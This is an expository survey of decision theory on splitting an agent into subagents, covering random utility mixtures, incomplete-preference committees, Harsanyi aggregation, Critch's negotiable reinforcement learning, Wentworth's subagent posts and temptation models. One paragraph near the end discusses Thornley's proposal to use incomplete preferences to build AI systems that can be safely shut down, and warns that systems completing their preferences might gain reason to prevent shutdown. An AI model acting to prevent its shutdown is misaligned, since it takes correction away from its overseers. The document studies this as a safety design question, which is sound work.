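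*Identification in the Random Utility Model* (Turansick, 2021) uses a network to explain the problem. Each ordering is a path that starts at the full set of alternatives and removes them one by one, from best to worst, until none remain. q(x, A) is the probability that flows along the link from A to the set left after x is removed. In the fruit example, half of the probability reaches {c, d} along the path that removes a first, and half along the path that removes b first. Half then leaves along the link that removes c, and half along the link that removes d. The frequencies determine the flow on every link, but not which incoming flow continues along which outgoing link.

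Turansick proves that this is essentially the only way uniqueness can fail. *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model* (Caradonna and Turansick, 2024) restates the result as follows. The frequencies determine a mixture uniquely exactly when it contains no separable pair. Two orderings are a separable pair if, for some k, they have the same top k alternatives but rank them differently, and also rank the remaining alternatives differently. For example, abcd and badc are separable with k = 2. The top k and the rest must each contain at least two alternatives, so uniqueness never fails with three alternatives or fewer.

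Whether a mixture is unique therefore depends only on which orderings have positive probability. If every ordering has positive probability and there are at least four alternatives, the mixture is never unique. The usual mixture behind the logit model, a standard model of choice in economics, is one example. The choice frequencies may still determine the logit model's parameters, but those parameters describe only one of the mixtures that fit the frequencies.

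Turansick shows that identifying which subagents exist is no easier than identifying their probabilities. If two different mixtures explain the same frequencies, then at least two of the mixtures that explain them contain different sets of orderings.

Caradonna and Turansick prove that two mixtures give identical frequencies exactly when a finite sequence of operations they call Ryser swaps turns one into the other. A Ryser swap takes equal probability from both orderings in a separable pair and gives it to the two orderings formed by exchanging their lower segments. For instance, exchanging the lower segments of abcd and badc gives abdc and bacd.

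Turning one mixture into another with the same frequencies sometimes takes more than one swap. With six alternatives, an equal mixture of abcdef, baefcd and cdbafe gives the same frequencies as an equal mixture of abefcd, bacdfe and cdbaef. We first exchange the last four letters of abcdef and baefcd, which gives abefcd and an intermediate ordering, bacdef, that belongs to neither mixture. Then we exchange the last two letters of bacdef and cdbafe, which gives bacdfe and cdbaef.

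### What it takes to make the mixture unique

One solution is to rule out some orderings in advance. Chambers and Turansick (2025), in *The limits of identification in discrete choice*, prove that the frequencies can determine every mixture of the permitted orderings only if there are at most (n − 2)2^(n−1) + 2 permitted orderings.

We can get this number by counting. With four alternatives, the record contains one free frequency for each of the six pairs, two for each of the four triples and three for the full menu, for a total of 6 + 8 + 3 = 17 free frequencies. A mixture of m orderings has m − 1 free probabilities, so 17 frequencies can determine the probabilities of at most 18 orderings.

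| Alternatives | All orderings | Most that can be permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 18 |
| 5 | 120 | 50 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 1,794 |

With nine alternatives, we must rule out more than 99.5% of all orderings. Even staying below the limit isn't enough, since Fishburn's example uses only four orderings.

Some restrictions do make the mixture unique. For instance, Apesteguia and colleagues (2017) assume that the alternatives have a known order, such as from left-wing to right-wing, and that we can line up the subagents so that each one agrees with this order on at least every pair where the previous one did. But Turansick points out that in the fruit example, the same frequencies give different subagents depending on which order we assume. The only mixture that qualifies is abcd with badc if the order is a, b, c, d, and abdc with bacd if it is a, b, d, c.

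We could also collect data that link an agent's choices across menus. If the same fruit-eater chose between a and b and then between c and d in the same mood, the pairs of choices would distinguish the two mixtures. Dardanoni and colleagues (2020) use data of this kind. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, mentions recent work by Dutta and colleagues, who recover the mixture from random binary choice paths, another richer type of data.

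A third solution is to offer gambles. Gul and Pesendorfer (2006) proved that if the alternatives are lotteries over prizes, and every subagent maximizes expected utility, the frequencies determine the mixture. Suppose the prizes are $0, $50 and $100, and set each subagent's utility to 0 for $0 and 1 for $100. Then only the utility of $50 can differ between subagents. We offer a choice between $50 for certain and a lottery that pays $100 with probability t and otherwise nothing. A subagent takes the lottery if its utility of $50 is below t, so by varying t we can find the whole distribution of that utility.

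With more prizes, we also need to know how the utilities of different prizes vary together. Lin's proof uses choices between similar lotteries to find the distribution of every weighted sum of the utilities. These distributions determine the joint distribution of the utilities, by the Cramér–Wold theorem.

In the fruit example, suppose each subagent's preference within a pair is equally strong, and we offer a coin toss between a and c or a coin toss between b and d. The subagent abcd strongly prefers the first toss, and badc strongly prefers the second. For abdc and bacd the two preferences cancel out, so a tiny improvement to either toss would make both choose it. We can therefore tell which mixture we have by how large an improvement it takes to change the agent's choices.

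People often violate expected utility, so Lin asks how far we can relax it and still have a unique mixture. Under disappointment aversion, each subagent has one extra parameter for how much weight it gives to results below the lottery's overall value, and Lin proves that the mixture is still unique. Under weighted expected utility, where each prize has a weight as well as a utility, the mixture is unique with three prizes but not with four or more. Both models belong to a broader class, betweenness preferences, for which uniqueness can also fail. Having few parameters or being close to expected utility is not enough to make the mixture unique, and Lin leaves open what property of a class of preferences would be.

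## Splitting an agent that cannot rank everything

Lotteries also help us split an agent whose preferences are steady but have gaps. Suppose someone has two job offers, one better paid and one closer to home, and prefers neither. If they are indifferent, an extra $100 on either salary would make them prefer that job. If they still prefer neither after the raise, they haven't ranked the jobs. Subagents that together recover such an agent have to reproduce its gaps as well as its rankings.

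### A committee that must agree

Write p ≽ q if the agent considers lottery p at least as good as lottery q. The standard theorem on expected utility, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern, makes four assumptions about this relation:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, p ≽ q or q ≽ p.
- Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- Independence: if p ≽ q, then λp + (1 − λ)r ≽ λq + (1 − λ)r for any lottery r and any λ between 0 and 1.
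- Continuity: if pₙ ≽ qₙ for every n, and the two sequences converge to p and q, then p ≽ q.

An agent that satisfies all four ranks lotteries by the average of a single utility function. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, drop the first assumption and keep the rest. They prove that, if the set of prizes is compact (as every finite set is), there is a set U of utility functions such that

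p ≽ q exactly when E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where E_p(u) is the average of u under p. Each function in U is a subagent, and the whole prefers one lottery to another only if no subagent objects. This is a team decomposition, since every member has a say in every comparison.

For example, take an agent with two members, Mia and Leo, and three prizes.

| | a | b | c | Even lottery over a and c |
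|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Leo | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |

The agent doesn't rank a against b, because Mia prefers a and Leo prefers b. It doesn't rank c against b either. But an even lottery over a and c is better than b for both members, so the agent prefers the lottery. A lottery that gives a with probability t and c otherwise is worth 3t to Mia and 3(1 − t) to Leo, so it is at least as good as b for both whenever t is between 1/3 and 2/3.

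When the menu contains only the three prizes, nothing beats b, so an agent that rejects only beaten alternatives keeps b. The committees in the previous section accept their members' top picks, so they would keep only a and c.

The theorem's proof finds the members from the changes that the agent approves:

1. Describe a move from q to p by the change in each prize's probability. Moving from b to the even lottery is the change (½, −1, ½).
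2. By independence, the agent's approval depends only on the proportions of the changes, and not on the lottery it starts from.
3. By transitivity, an agent that approves two changes also approves their sum. The approved changes therefore form a convex cone, and continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary.
4. Any such cone is the set of solutions to some collection of linear inequalities. Each inequality is one member's utility function.

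For Mia and Leo, the agent approves a change (x, y, z) if 3x + y ≥ 0 and y + 3z ≥ 0. For the move from b to the even lottery, both sums are ½.

### How far the preferences determine the committee

Dubra and colleagues prove that two sets of utility functions represent the same preferences exactly when the same functions can be built from each set by multiplying by nonnegative numbers, adding functions together, adding constants and taking limits.

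We can therefore replace Mia's utilities (3, 1, 0) with (6, 2, 0) or (4, 2, 1) without changing the agent. Unanimity doesn't depend on how large Mia's gain is relative to Leo's loss. We can also add a third member with the average of their utilities, (1.5, 1, 1.5), because this member approves every change that Mia and Leo both approve. But we can't remove Mia or Leo, because neither one's utilities are a multiple of the other's plus a constant. Apart from rescaling their utilities or adding constants to them, Mia and Leo are the only two-member committee that recovers this agent.

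Without lotteries, the agent's preferences would not single out one pair of subagents. The agent ranks none of the three prizes against each other, and any ranking of the prizes, paired with its reverse, reproduces this lack of ranking. There are three such pairs.

Some agents cannot be split into a finite committee. *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2014) gives an example with four prizes, where the committee has a member with utilities (1, s, t, −1 − s − t) for each pair s and t with s² + t² ≤ 1. These utilities form a disc, whereas any finite committee would give a polygon.

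The economist Robert Aumann began this line of work in 1962 by looking for a single utility function that agrees with every ranking the agent has. For Mia and Leo, the sum of their utilities, (3, 2, 3), is such a function. Dubra and colleagues prove that one always exists under their assumptions, but we can't recover the agent from it. The function (3, 2, 3) ranks a above b and treats a and c as equals, but the agent makes neither comparison. Maximizing it gives us one choice that nothing beats, while the whole committee gives us all such choices.

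### When one approval is enough

We can keep Mia and Leo but change the rule so that p is at least as good as q if either of them thinks so. We call the even lottery L.

- b is at least as good as a, because Leo prefers b.
- a is at least as good as L, because Mia gets 3 from a and 1.5 from L.
- b is not at least as good as L, because both members get 1 from b and 1.5 from L.

So the agent's preferences are complete but not transitive. *Justifiable preferences* (Lehrer and Teper, 2011) introduced this rule for members who share one utility function but have different probabilities. *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2015) proves a version for lotteries, in which the members' utilities differ. It shows that an agent has this form exactly when its preferences satisfy completeness, independence, continuity and one further condition: if p and q are both strictly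 better than r, so is a 50-50 lottery over p and q.

The two rules use the same information about the members. When one approval is enough, the agent strictly prefers L to b only because both members do, and it treats any two options they disagree about as equally good. When the members must agree, the agent leaves such a pair unranked. To find out which rule an agent follows, we have to see whether it will swap between two such options, a and b. An agent whose members must agree refuses to swap either one for the other, while an agent that needs only one approval will swap in both directions.

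Allowing both can lose the agent money. An agent that starts with L could swap it for a with Mia's approval, then swap a for b with Leo's. Both members would then pay to get L back, and the cycle could repeat. Hara and colleagues note that an agent without cycles of strict preference is safe from any scheme in which every trade is a strict improvement. But the first two swaps here are between options that the agent treats as equally good. The agent could protect itself by swapping only for something strictly better, and would then trade just like a cautious unanimous committee. Or it could remember that it once held L and refuse to end up with anything worse.

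### Rules that use coalitions

Hara and colleagues combine the two rules by grouping the members into coalitions, which may overlap. The agent considers p at least as good as q if every coalition contains someone who approves. If each coalition has one member, everyone must approve. If all the members form a single coalition, one approval is enough. With three members and a coalition for each pair, the agent follows majority rule, because every pair contains someone who approves exactly when at least two of the three members approve.

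Majority rule can produce cycles. If three members rank the prizes a, b and c in the orders abc, bca and cab, then two of them prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. The paper's 2019 version recommends its results for decision-makers made up of distinct individuals, because their group preferences routinely violate transitivity.

The agent's properties depend on how the coalitions overlap. For continuous preferences over lotteries on a compact set of prizes, Hara and colleagues prove that completeness corresponds to being able to choose coalitions so that every two share a member. If the agent also has no cycles of strict preference, we can choose coalitions that all share the same member. A shared member prevents cycles because, when preferences are complete, the agent strictly prefers p to q only if everyone in some coalition does. That coalition includes the shared member,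 so a cycle for the agent would also be a cycle for this member, which is impossible because the member ranks lotteries by utility.

Such an agent can still show preference reversals. In experiments that began with Slovic and Lichtenstein (1968), many people preferred a likely small win to an unlikely large one, but asked a higher price to give up the large one. A committee that needs only one member's approval can't produce this reversal, because its strict preferences are transitive. Hara and colleagues construct a committee that can, with three members, u, v and w, and the coalitions {u, v} and {v, w}.

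This rule is so flexible that it excludes very little. Any agent can be split into coalitions if its preferences satisfy independence, which here means that mixing a third lottery into both options never changes how they compare. Nishimura and Ok (2016), in *Utility representation of an incomplete and nontransitive preference relation*, prove a similar result without lotteries. If the set of alternatives is compact and the agent considers each alternative at least as good as itself, continuous preferences are enough. So we learn almost nothing from finding coalitions that fit an agent, just as we learn nothing from finding orderings if the ordering used can depend freely on the menu.

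### Adding up the members

An agent could also fill all its gaps by deciding how much each member counts. John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 describes the result. Suppose that every member and the whole rank lotteries by expected utility, with no gaps. Danan and colleagues state the theorem in two parts:

- If the whole is indifferent whenever all the members are, then its utility function is u₀ = θ₁u₁ + … + θₙuₙ + γ, where the weights θᵢ may be negative and γ is a constant.
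- If the whole also considers p at least as good as q whenever all the members do, we can choose weights that are all zero or positive.

As in the committee theorem, the whole must approve every change that all the members approve, so its utility function must be one that the members generate.

If Mia and Leo count equally, the whole has the utilities (3, 2, 3). If Mia counts twice as much, it has (6, 3, 3), which ranks a first and b and c equally. These weights depend on the units, so if we double all of Mia's utilities, we have to halve her weight to get the same agent.

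We can't work out the members from the sum. The utilities (3, 2, 3) are also the sum of (0, 5, 0) and (3, −3, 3), which belong to a member who wants only b and a member who dislikes it. We can make anyone a member of any complete agent by adding a second member whose utilities are the agent's minus the first member's. Even if we know the members, we may not know their weights. The same sum could come from Mia and Leo at weight 1 each, or from the third member from earlier, whose utilities were (1.5, 1, 1.5), alone at weight 2.

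The gaps in an agent's rankings are therefore better evidence about its subagents than the rankings themselves. We could learn about Mia and Leo from the committee with gaps because nobody had settled their disagreement. Once someone settles it, the agent looks like a single individual.

Danan and colleagues show that there are also cases in between, where a whole keeps some gaps by using a range of weights. Suppose the agent accepts a change only if it is an improvement at every ratio of weights from 2:1 in Mia's favour to 2:1 in Leo's. It then acts as a unanimous committee of two members with utilities (6, 3, 3) and (3, 3, 6). This agent prefers both a and c to b, and leaves only a and c unranked. Its smallest committee consists of these two compromise members, not Mia and Leo themselves.

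### Members who disagree about the facts

So far, everyone has known the probabilities. Suppose instead that Mia thinks the chance of rain on Saturday is 90% and Leo thinks it is 10%. They own a car together. For each of them, having the car alone is worth 1, sharing it for the day is worth 0.8, and doing without it is worth 0.

They could agree that Mia gets the car if it rains and Leo gets it if the sun shines. Each expects 0.9 from this deal, so both prefer it to sharing. A scheduling program could instead decide for them, using a single probability of rain, π, and giving Mia's utilities the weight w and Leo's the weight 1 − w. The program scores the deal at πw + (1 − π)(1 − w) and sharing at 0.8. With equal weights, the deal scores 0.5 for any π, so the program makes them share, although both would prefer the deal.

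Other settings of π and w don't help much. The program can't use a probability above 0.9, because it would then sometimes bet on rain when Mia and Leo both thought a lottery with known odds gave a better chance of the same prize. For the same reason, it can't use a probability below 0.1. Within these limits, the program prefers the deal only if Mia or Leo has a weight of at least 7/8, because 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8. As the value of sharing rises towards 0.9, the required weight rises towards 1, so the program must come close to ignoring one of them to respect everything they agree on.

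Danan and colleagues credit the general result to several researchers, including Philippe Mongin (1995). If the members and the whole each have their own probabilities and utilities, a reasonable aggregation is impossible unless all the members share the same beliefs. Pooling the two forecasts into one doesn't solve the problem, since we allowed the program any forecast between them.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, avoids the impossibility by no longer requiring the whole to have a single set of beliefs. He asks what policy two parties with different beliefs should choose for a machine that will observe the world and act for them both. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for both parties, each judging by their own beliefs. Assuming that the machine can randomize between policies, Critch proves that the Pareto optimal policies are exactly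 those that maximize

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

for some weights. Mia's utilities are averaged with Mia's probabilities here, and Leo's with Leo's.

After each observation, the machine must therefore multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to the observation. If Mia and Leo start with weights of ½ each and it rains, Mia's weight becomes ½ × 0.9 = 0.45 and Leo's becomes ½ × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Mia the car is then worth 0.45 and sharing it is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so Mia gets the car, as in the deal. If it is sunny, the weights are reversed and Leo gets the car.

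The shift continues with every prediction. If they make the same independent forecasts for three Saturdays and all three are sunny, Leo's weight is 0.9³ / 0.1³ = 729 times Mia's. Mia could agree to this in advance because she thought three sunny Saturdays had a one-in-a-thousand chance. If she and Leo had had the same beliefs, the ratio of their weights would never have changed, and the policy would have been Harsanyi's fixed sum.

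Critch also proves that the machine acts like a single agent that is uncertain which of two worlds it is in. In one world, Mia's beliefs are true and only her utilities count, and in the other, the same holds for Leo. The weights are the probabilities of the two worlds, so they change as beliefs do. But this agent's values depend on whose beliefs are right, so we can't describe it by separate probabilities and utilities over Saturdays. Critch's result also assumes that each party knows what the other believes and that neither wants to change their mind because of it.

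This means that a member's influence need not be a fixed number. Estimates of Mia's weight made before and after the three Saturdays would differ greatly, even though neither the members nor the policy had changed.

### Would the members merge?

"Why Subagents?", a 2019 post by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, used unanimous committees to challenge the common argument that an agent must either maximize some utility function or waste resources. Wentworth described an agent that keeps what it has unless something else is clearly better. No utility function describes its preferences, but it never accepts a series of trades that returns it to where it started. His main example was a financial market, where each trader refuses any trade that makes them worse off. The order of trades affects who becomes rich, so it can also affect the final prices and holdings.

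Wentworth argued that we can view any such agent as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. Suppose there are finitely many options. If the agent leaves x and y unranked, then one full ranking consistent with its preferences puts x above y and another puts y above x. If we collect two such rankings for every unranked pair and give each ranking to a committee member, the members all prefer one option to another exactly when the original agent does. The order dimension of the agent's preferences is the smallest number of rankings that can recover them this way.

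Wentworth changed his mind four years later in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with a colleague. The post credits Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with the counterargument that the members would gain by signing a contract, and illustrates it with John and David, who must choose a pizza together.

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |
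| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |

John and David start with a plain cheese pizza, worth 0 to both, and receive random offers to trade the pizza they have for another. Either can veto a trade. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes a trade from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. Under the contract, each gives up his veto, so they sometimes move from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

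Whether the contract benefits both of them depends on the number of offers. Suppose each offer is equally likely to be any of the three toppings.

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two offers, no contract | 2/9 | 4/9 | 3/9 | 19/9 | 19/9 |
| Two offers, contract | 1/9 | 5/9 | 3/9 | 20/9 | 20/9 |
| Four offers, no contract | 8/81 | 46/81 | 27/81 | 181/81 | 181/81 |
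| Four offers, contract | 1/81 | 65/81 | 15/81 | 176/81 | 212/81 |

Both gain if there are two offers, but with four there are so many chances to trade anchovy for pepperoni that David loses and would refuse to sign.

The post's solution is to randomize. With four offers, John could give up his veto for certain, while a random draw decides whether David must give up his. They end with anchovy 40/81 of the time if only John gives up his veto, and 15/81 of the time if both do. If David has a 52% chance of having to give up his, the overall chance of anchovy is 27/81, the same as without a contract. The chance of mushroom then falls from 8/81 to 1/81, and the chance of pepperoni rises from 46/81 to 53/81. Both averages rise to 188/81.

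The post calls preferences strongly incomplete if the agent prefers one option to another and does not rank a third against either. It argues that an agent with such preferences can always improve on them in this way, and that any agent without them already maximizes a utility function. Mia and Leo prefer L to b but do not rank a against either, so their preferences are strongly incomplete and the argument applies to them too.

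After the contract, John and David maximize a weighted sum of their utilities, whatever the random draw decides. David's utility has a weight of 2/3 and John's has a weight of 1/3. In that sum, mushroom scores 4/3, and pepperoni and anchovy each score 7/3. A single person with those tastes could make all the same trades, so it's hard to tell that there were ever two members.

### How strong the merger argument is

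*Why Not Subagents?* lists several problems with its own argument. John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, since neither accepts a worse pizza in the hope of exchanging it for a better one. If they did look ahead, the value of a pizza would depend on the time left and on what they had learned about future offers, so they would have to agree on a policy instead of a fixed ranking. They might also disagree about which offers are likely. The post suggests that bets or insurance could then replace the simple contract. Critch's result supports this, but it also means the merged agent would not have one fixed utility function over pizzas.

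Another objection is that a committee may only be a way to describe an agent, with no actual members who could negotiate. Someone may leave two jobs unranked because they lack information or haven't had time to think. This is a good objection to talk of contracts, but the agent can still gain by changing how it trades. A single agent with John and David's joint preferences also prefers pepperoni to mushroom, so the change would make it better off by its own standards. The post also makes this point, and adds that a designer or natural selection could make the change for the agent.

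An agent can collect the gain without completing its preferences. Before the four offers begin, it can compare whole plans for trading and reject any plan if another is better for both members. By Critch's theorem, it will then act on those four offers as if it were maximizing a weighted sum. But it still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni, and if someone later offers it a single swap it hadn't planned for, it can keep what it has.

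How much this answer achieves depends on what the agent can foresee. If its weights favour John today and David tomorrow, a single plan for both days may be better for both John and David. An agent that could plan for every offer it will receive would therefore have reason to use the same weights throughout, and would look like a utility maximizer. An agent that keeps receiving offers it didn't foresee can have lasting gaps in its preferences without rejecting any better plan it knew about.

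The disagreement matters in practice because the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that people can safely shut down. A system that doesn't rank a long period of operation against a short one has no reason to give anything up to prevent or cause its shutdown. If such systems tend to complete their preferences, they would lose this protection. *Why Not Subagents?* concludes that the proposal needs a way around the paper's argument.

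Real markets give some evidence against rapid merging. Most economists deny that a typical market acts like a single utility maximizer. According to the post, if they're right, someone could make money by arranging the missing contracts and taking a share of the gains. But someone must also find the parties, agree on the odds and enforce the promises. Where the costs of doing so exceed the gains, the members have no reason to merge.

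## Splitting an agent with a self-control problem

Once an agent's members have merged, its choices no longer reveal them, but we may still detect them if the agent would rather not have certain options. Suppose someone goes to a vegetarian restaurant to avoid being offered a burger. If she had a single ranking of dishes and cared only about what she ate, she would have no reason to do this, because she could ignore any dish she didn't want. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, give the example of Christmas clubs, savings schemes that were popular for years although, unlike ordinary accounts, they paid no interest.

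We now describe the agent by its ranking of menus, and the subagents together must give back that ranking. A split can do this and still be wrong about what the agent later picks from each menu. Preferring a short menu also doesn't always indicate a self-control problem, since someone may prefer it only because long menus are tiring to read.

### A planner and many doers

Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin published their model of self-control in 1981. Shefrin (2025) calls it the first formal economic model to treat one decision-maker as two systems. In the 1978 working paper, a person has a single planner and one doer for each period. Each doer controls spending in its own period and cares only about that period. The planner cares about how satisfied all the doers are over the person's life.

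Suppose the person earns 100 in each of three years and can borrow without interest. Left alone, the first doer borrows 200, spends 300 and leaves nothing for the other two. The planner can prevent this by imposing a rule, such as a ban on borrowing, which limits the first doer to 100. Or it can change what the doer enjoys, for example by making it feel guilty about spending. Guilt makes every level of spending less pleasant, which the planner also counts as a loss, so it stops adding guilt when any more would hurt the present doer as much as it helped the later ones.

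Shefrin and Thaler compare the planner to a bank owner who hires an employee to approve loans. The owner can make the employee follow a scoring formula, or allow some discretion and adjust the employee's incentives. They use the same idea to explain why some students turn down subsidized loans at 3%, even though they could put the money in a savings account for a sure gain. A general rule against borrowing protects the students from their own doers, but it also rules out good loans like these.

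This model combines both kinds of decomposition. Which doer acts depends on the date, and the planner works alongside each doer in turn. But the model doesn't include a method for inferring the planner's and doers' preferences from the agent's behaviour.

### Set betweenness

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, solve this problem for a person who chooses a menu in the morning and a dish from it at lunch. Suppose she would rather commit to a salad than to a burger. Her ranking of menus then tells us how she expects lunch to go:

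- If the menu with both dishes is as good as the salad alone, the burger doesn't tempt her.
- If it is only as good as the burger alone, she expects to give in.
- If it is worse than the salad but better than the burger, she expects to resist, at a cost.

The theory covers menus of lotteries over dishes. For menus A and C, the mixture αA + (1 − α)C contains every lottery that gives something from A with probability α and something from C otherwise. Gul and Pesendorfer make four assumptions about the ranking ≽:

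1. **Preference relation:** ≽ is complete and transitive.
2. **Strong continuity:** for every menu A, the menus at least as good as A form a closed set, and so do the menus that are no better than A.
3. **Independence:** if A ≻ B and 0 < α < 1, then αA + (1 − α)C ≻ αB + (1 − α)C.
4. **Set betweenness:** if A ≽ B, then A ≽ A ∪ B ≽ B.

The first three extend the usual assumptions about lotteries to menus. For the fourth, suppose that a dish she doesn't pick can only hurt her, and that only the most tempting dish matters. Let x be her pick from A ∪ B and let y be the most tempting dish there. At least one of the two menus contains x, and picking x from that menu is at least as easy as picking it from A ∪ B, so A ∪ B is no better than that menu. At least one menu, possibly the other one, contains y. She could pick anything on that menu from A ∪ B while facing the same temptation, so A ∪ B is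 no worse than that menu. The value of A ∪ B therefore lies between the values of A and B.

Gul and Pesendorfer prove that the four assumptions hold exactly when there are two continuous utility functions, u and v, each averaged over lotteries in the usual way, such that she ranks menus by

V(A) = max (u + v) − max v,

where both maxima are over the dishes in A. For a menu with one dish, the two v terms cancel and leave u, so u describes what she would commit to. The function v describes what tempts her.

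| | u | v | u + v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Burger | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The salad alone is worth 5 − 0 = 5 and the burger alone is worth 4 − 1 = 3. With both on the menu, the highest u + v is 5 and the highest v is 1, so the menu is worth 4, the average of the two. She is therefore indifferent between keeping both dishes available until lunch and tossing a coin in the morning to commit to one.

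### Two subagents that settle on one dish

We can read the formula as a team of two subagents, one with utilities u and the other with utilities v. At lunch they choose the dish with the highest u + v, which here is the salad. By picking x, the agent loses max v − v(x), which Gul and Pesendorfer interpret as the cost of self-control. When she picks the salad over the burger, this cost is 1 − 0 = 1, so a menu with both dishes is worth 4 rather than 5, even though she always picks the salad.

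At lunch she looks like a single individual with utilities 5 and 4. We could split those numbers between two members in any way we liked, as with Harsanyi's weighted sum, but her ranking of menus determines the split. We get u from the one-dish menus. Adding the burger lowers the menu's value from 5 to 4, so v is 1 higher for the burger than for the salad.

This method works only if she resists the burger. If v were 3 for the burger, she would pick it, and the menu would be worth 6 − 3 = 3. Any v of 2 or more would give the same value. To measure a stronger temptation, we have to weaken it, for example by offering a lottery with only a small chance of the burger.

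Gul and Pesendorfer prove that u and v are unique, apart from added constants and a common change of scale, if she sometimes exercises self-control and neither function is constant or a rescaled version of the other or of the other's opposite. In this model, her preferences between menus then determine both subagents, including their relative scale, so doubling v alone would describe a different person.

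The proof also shows that every finite menu is worth the same to her as a menu with only two of its dishes, the one she picks and the one that tempts her most.

### An alter ego that takes control at random

A disjunctive decomposition explains the same morning differently. Chatterjee and Krishna (2009), in *A "Dual Self" Representation for Stochastic Temptation*, propose that an alter ego appears at random and makes the second choice. If it takes control with a fixed probability p, the value of a menu is

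V(A) = (1 − p) × (the highest u in A) + p × (u of the alter ego's favourite in A).

The alter ego picks the dish with the highest v and breaks ties in favour of u. For p = 1/2, the menu with both dishes is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × 3 = 4, and the one-dish menus are still worth 5 and 3. This person ranks the three menus as the first one does, but she eats the burger half the time. She is indifferent to the coin toss because the menu with both dishes amounts to one for her.

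Chatterjee and Krishna also start from axioms on first-period preferences. We can compare their model with Gul and Pesendorfer's by checking the four assumptions above against the formula. The ranking is complete and transitive because the formula assigns each menu a number. Independence also holds, because the favourites from a mixture of two menus are mixtures of the favourites from each.

Continuity can fail. Suppose the salad is slightly more tempting than the burger, and we gradually make the burger more tempting. When the burger becomes more tempting than the salad, the alter ego switches to the burger and the menu's value falls at once from 5 to 4. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the value falls smoothly.

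Set betweenness can also fail. Suppose a second restaurant serves fish (u = 6, v = 0) and doughnuts (u = 0, v = ½).

| Menu | Costly self-control | Alter ego, p = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Salad, burger | 4 | 4 |
| Fish, doughnut | 5.5 | 3 |
| All four | 5 | 4.5 |

In the right-hand column, all four dishes together are better than either restaurant's menu. She can now pick the fish when she is in control, and the alter ego takes the burger instead of the much worse doughnut. Set betweenness doesn't allow this, because it assumes that a dish she wouldn't pick herself can't help her.

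Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, criticize set betweenness because it excludes a person who doesn't know what will tempt her. Suppose she craves chocolate on a third of days, crisps on another third and nothing on the rest, and always gives in if the snack is available. If salad is worth 5 to her and either snack is worth 2, a menu of salad and one snack is worth 4 on average, and a menu of salad and both snacks is worth 3. Combining two menus worth 4 therefore gives one worth 3, which set betweenness rules out. A single alter ego can't explain this either, since only its favourite item on the menu would matter, so we need one for each snack.

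### Why menus alone cannot separate the two

Suppose the restaurant replaces the burger with one that is just as tempting but much less healthy, so that v is still 1 but u falls to 1. Under Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, the menu with both dishes is still worth 5 − 1 = 4, because she picks the salad and resists the same temptation. With a fixed chance of takeover, it is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × 1 = 3. The loss from having the burger on the menu depends on how tempting it is under Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, but on how bad it is for her under a fixed chance of takeover. We can therefore distinguish the two models by how she values the menu with each burger, without observing what she eats.

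But we can repair the disjunctive model by adding more subagents. *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence* (Dekel and Lipman, 2012) proves that, for any person who fits Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, randomly selected subagents can give every menu the same value as the formula does. Each subagent has the utility function v + ku, where k is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A subagent with a higher k gives more weight to what the person would commit to.

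For the original burger, a subagent scores the salad at 5k and the burger at 1 + 3k. It picks the burger if k is below ½, which is half the time. For the unhealthy burger, the scores are 5k and 1 + k, so it picks the burger if k is below ¼, which is a quarter of the time. The menu with the unhealthy burger is worth ¾ × 5 + ¼ × 1 = 4, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model.

| Model | Value with original burger | How often she eats it | Value with unhealthy burger | How often she eats it |
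|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly self-control | 4 | Never | 4 | Never |
| One alter ego, p = ½ | 4 | ½ | 3 | ½ |
| Subagents with varying k | 4 | ½ | 4 | ¼ |

Each menu has the same value in the first row as in the third, however many dishes we add. So we can't tell from any ranking of menus whether her subagents settle jointly or take turns.

Dekel and Lipman also prove that if one subagent at a time has full control, the agent's ranking of menus uniquely determines the probabilities of the different temptations. If Gul and Pesendorfer's v varies at random instead, any ranking that fits the model fits it in infinitely many ways. The uniqueness result assumes that subagents take turns having control, so it does not show that people actually work this way.

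Bénabou and Pycia's *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control* derives the same probabilities from a contest between a planner and a doer. The doer wants the dish with the highest v, and the planner wants the one with the highest u + v. Each exerts effort, and its chance of winning is its share of the total effort. With the original burger, the doer gains 1 by winning and the planner gains 5 − 4 = 1. In equilibrium, each exerts ¼ and wins half the time. With the unhealthy burger, the planner gains 5 − 2 = 3 by winning, so it exerts three times as much effort as the doer and loses a quarter of the time.

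The contest therefore explains why the chance of takeover would depend on the menu. Bénabou and Pycia also let cues such as smells favour the doer. If the smell of the grill triples the effect of the doer's effort, the odds on the original burger rise from 1:1 to 3:1, and the menu's value falls to ¼ × 5 + ¾ × 3 = 3.5. They present the contest as an interpretation of Gul and Pesendorfer's formula. It reproduces the formula's menu values but predicts different meals, because the planner sometimes loses.

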